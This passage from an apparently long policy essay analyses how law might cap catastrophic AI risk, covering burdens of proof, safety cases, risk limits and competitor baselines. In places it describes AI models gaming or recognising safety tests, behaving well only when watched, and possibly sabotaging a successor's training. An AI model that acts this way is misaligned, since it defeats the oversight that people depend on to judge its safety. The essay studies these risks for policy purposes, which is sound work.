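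The standard of proof also matters. If six out of ten experts put the chance above 1%, a regulator might argue that the risk more likely than not exceeds the limit. The company would reply that a vote among experts is not a measurement. The regulator could cite *Benzene*, in which the Supreme Court let OSHA rely on assumptions that reputable scientists supported, but the experts' estimates would still be a weak basis for closing a business.

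Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody can apply such a limit to a risk that nobody can measure. They want limits on risk to inform decisions, but not determine them, as long as estimates remain unreliable. A developer that exceeded a limit might have to notify the regulator, which could then have a veto. The paper also describes how other industries combine a limit with the reasonably practicable standard, as HSE does.

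The objection is much weaker if the company has the burden of proof, because the regulator then needs no estimate of its own. Anthropic voluntarily accepted a similar burden with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that its tests had not definitely shown that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but Anthropic could not rule it out and applied stricter safeguards. Anthropic could respond to the doubt by adding safeguards, but the imaginary company has none left to add.

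A rule that counted every doubt against the developer would stop almost any new technology, since nobody has long-term data on something new. Such a rule should apply only under a set condition, such as HSE's requirement of good reason to think that serious harm might occur. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine because nobody trusted the controls, but the chemical was already known to cause cancer.

### What would count as proof

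If the law forbids release until a developer has demonstrated alignment, a developer that cannot do so must wait, even if every expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million.

*Taking control* (2023) proposes a strict version that would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had positive evidence of safety. It also concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". The developer would need the evidence before starting the most dangerous work, so tests of the finished system would come too late. It would need evidence about the training method itself.

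Much depends on whether the law requires proof of alignment or only of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential paper by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer can make. It can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop the system if it tried, that the system is trustworthy, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. A developer that can't verify alignment can't argue that its system is trustworthy. If the law requires only proof of safety, the developer of a weak system can still rely on the system's inability to do much harm. The developer of a powerful system would have to rely on controls, which is harder when the developer is unsure how well its models understand its monitoring, as Anthropic is.

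Wasil and colleagues describe a test that would address the central difficulty. Testers would train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to follow them only while being watched. The developer would then have to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internal workings, using only cases where both behave identically. Santos-Grueiro's argument that tests can't distinguish such models assumes that evaluators see only outward behaviour, so it would not apply to this test. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no result from such research that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. There has been progress since. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity during a test and made it behave as it did with real users. But they had trained that model to recognise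 tests, so they knew what to look for.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) observes that existing AI rules provide no technical way to check whether a system meets a limit, and proposes statistical certification modelled on aviation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Such testing is practical for software that reads X-rays, but it proves little about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a trial, or about a disaster that would be unacceptable even once.

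Critics doubt that developers should rely this heavily on written safety arguments. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with very large effects. Feakins and colleagues report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case starts when development does and records the evidence throughout, but they accept that a bad one is a bureaucratic exercise, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

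This is a strong reason not to let developers judge their own proof. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework that says its developer should deploy a system only if the safeguards "have proven effective", but that gives no proof and doesn't mention outside verification. Raman and colleagues propose that governments decide which risks are intolerable and that developers demonstrate safety. They hope this would encourage companies to release models in stages, so that outsiders could check each one.

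The table applies each structure to the imaginary company, using the 1% limit and the 50 million lives saved.

| Structure | What decides the case | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reduction duty | The company shows that no further measure is reasonably practicable | Release | Treating non-release as a measure |
| Feasibility duty | The company has done all that the industry can manage | Release | A new measure that the industry can afford |
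| Benefit-risk test, burden on the company | Nobody can show that the chance is below about 0.6% | No release | Good evidence of a lower chance, or larger benefits |
| Limit of 1%, burden on the regulator | Nobody can show that the chance is above 1% | Release | Good evidence of a higher chance |
| Limit of 1%, burden on the company | Nobody can show that the chance is below 1% | No release | Good evidence of a lower chance |
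| Proof of alignment | No accepted method of proof exists | No release | An accepted method, and a system that passes |

### If not releasing the system counts as a measure

Duties to reduce risk can stop an activity, although the results for the two reduction duties seem to suggest otherwise. British prohibition notices and the temporary ban on entering the tigers' cages at Howletts are examples. It is more plausible that these duties cannot stop an operator who has taken every precaution and wants to carry on, but that depends on whether refraining from an activity counts as a measure, which British law has not settled.

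If it does, a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths counts as an expected loss of 80 million lives. At £2 million each, avoiding that loss is worth £160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. No company could show that its lost profits were grossly disproportionate to that. Even a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, or £16 billion, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises that to £160 billion.

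These figures are only an illustration. The £2 million is again an assumed round number, and nobody designed values of this kind to be applied to the end of humanity.

The duty could even be stricter than the benefit-risk test. Suppose a court counted the 50 million lives the system would save, worth £100 trillion at the same price, as part of the cost of withholding it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, withholding the system avoids an expected loss worth only £16 trillion, so the system passes the benefit-risk test. But £100 trillion is only about six times £16 trillion, so the company would still have to withhold the system if the disproportion factor were 10, though not if it were 3.

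Postponing the release is an intermediate case. HSE already counts a temporary shutdown to install a safety measure as part of that measure's cost, so a company might well have to pause while it installed an existing measure. It is much less clear that the duty could require a company to wait for a technique that nobody has invented, because no one could say how long that would take.

The larger difficulty is that a severe enough outcome outweighs everything else in the calculation. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The calculation then gives much the same answer for a 10% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, although they call for very different responses. A harmless program could also fail the calculation if somebody invented a far-fetched scenario in which it might cause such a catastrophe.

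The same reasoning can also support release. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, that chance would also be worth £16 billion, and it would cancel out a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. The decision would then depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the reasonably practicable standard eases the problem, since a developer may deploy a system once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. This is unconvincing if withholding the system counts as a way to reduce risk, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The standard avoids the problem only by leaving that option out of the calculation, so that the developer can run out of measures to take.

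A risk limit handles severity better because the regulator considers severity once, when choosing the limit, instead of multiplying by it in every case. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would stop the imaginary company at any estimate in its range, but would allow a system if its developer could show that the chance was 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count in choosing the limit.

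### Competitors and moving baselines

Stopping a careful developer may leave AI development to a careless one. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The strength of this argument depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

Suppose a careful company's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If both release their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 4%. If the careful company stops, the total falls to 3%. Staying makes the world safer only if the company reduces the rival's risk by more than about one percentage point, perhaps by sharing safety research or persuading governments to act.

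Now suppose that only the first very powerful system matters, because whoever builds it determines what happens afterwards. If the careful company would have been first, its withdrawal raises the risk from 1% to 3%. People who disagree about whether one developer should stop often disagree about which of these assumptions is right, and there is little evidence to settle the question.

A law that binds every developer in one country doesn't bind their competitors abroad. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Chinese developers will therefore probably find it as hard to verify alignment as American developers do. That gives both governments a reason to want a common rule, though either might still reject one.

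Competition can also influence how developers measure risk. Many now report marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, much like the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues describe.

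Suppose the law lets each new model be up to 0.2 percentage points riskier than the most dangerous one already available. After 25 releases, the latest model could be five percentage points riskier than the most dangerous model at the start, without anyone breaking the law. European transport regulation avoids this with the principle that a new system may be no more dangerous than existing ones.

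Koessler and colleagues think that marginal risk is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They distinguish this from new dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, which have no earlier level of risk to subtract. They also warn against counting the risk expected from competitors in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

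### Limits that nobody can meet

If the company must prove that its risk is below the limit, a developer that cannot verify alignment cannot comply, nor could it comply with a requirement to prove alignment. A government under pressure may then waive or repeal the rule, as British ministers did for grinding wheels and President Trump did for chemical plants. But California's condition on new nuclear plants has survived for fifty years.

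One difference is that people already depended on the grinding wheels and the chemical plants, whereas California exempted reactors already under way. A limit on AI would probably last longer if it applied to new and more powerful systems and left existing ones in use. It would also be easier to defend if it were adopted before hospitals and banks came to rely on the systems it restricted.

But a rule that applies only at release might come too late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before release, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A misaligned system could do serious damage during that period, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. A limit or proof condition would have to cover internal use as well, when the company has even less evidence about how the system behaves.
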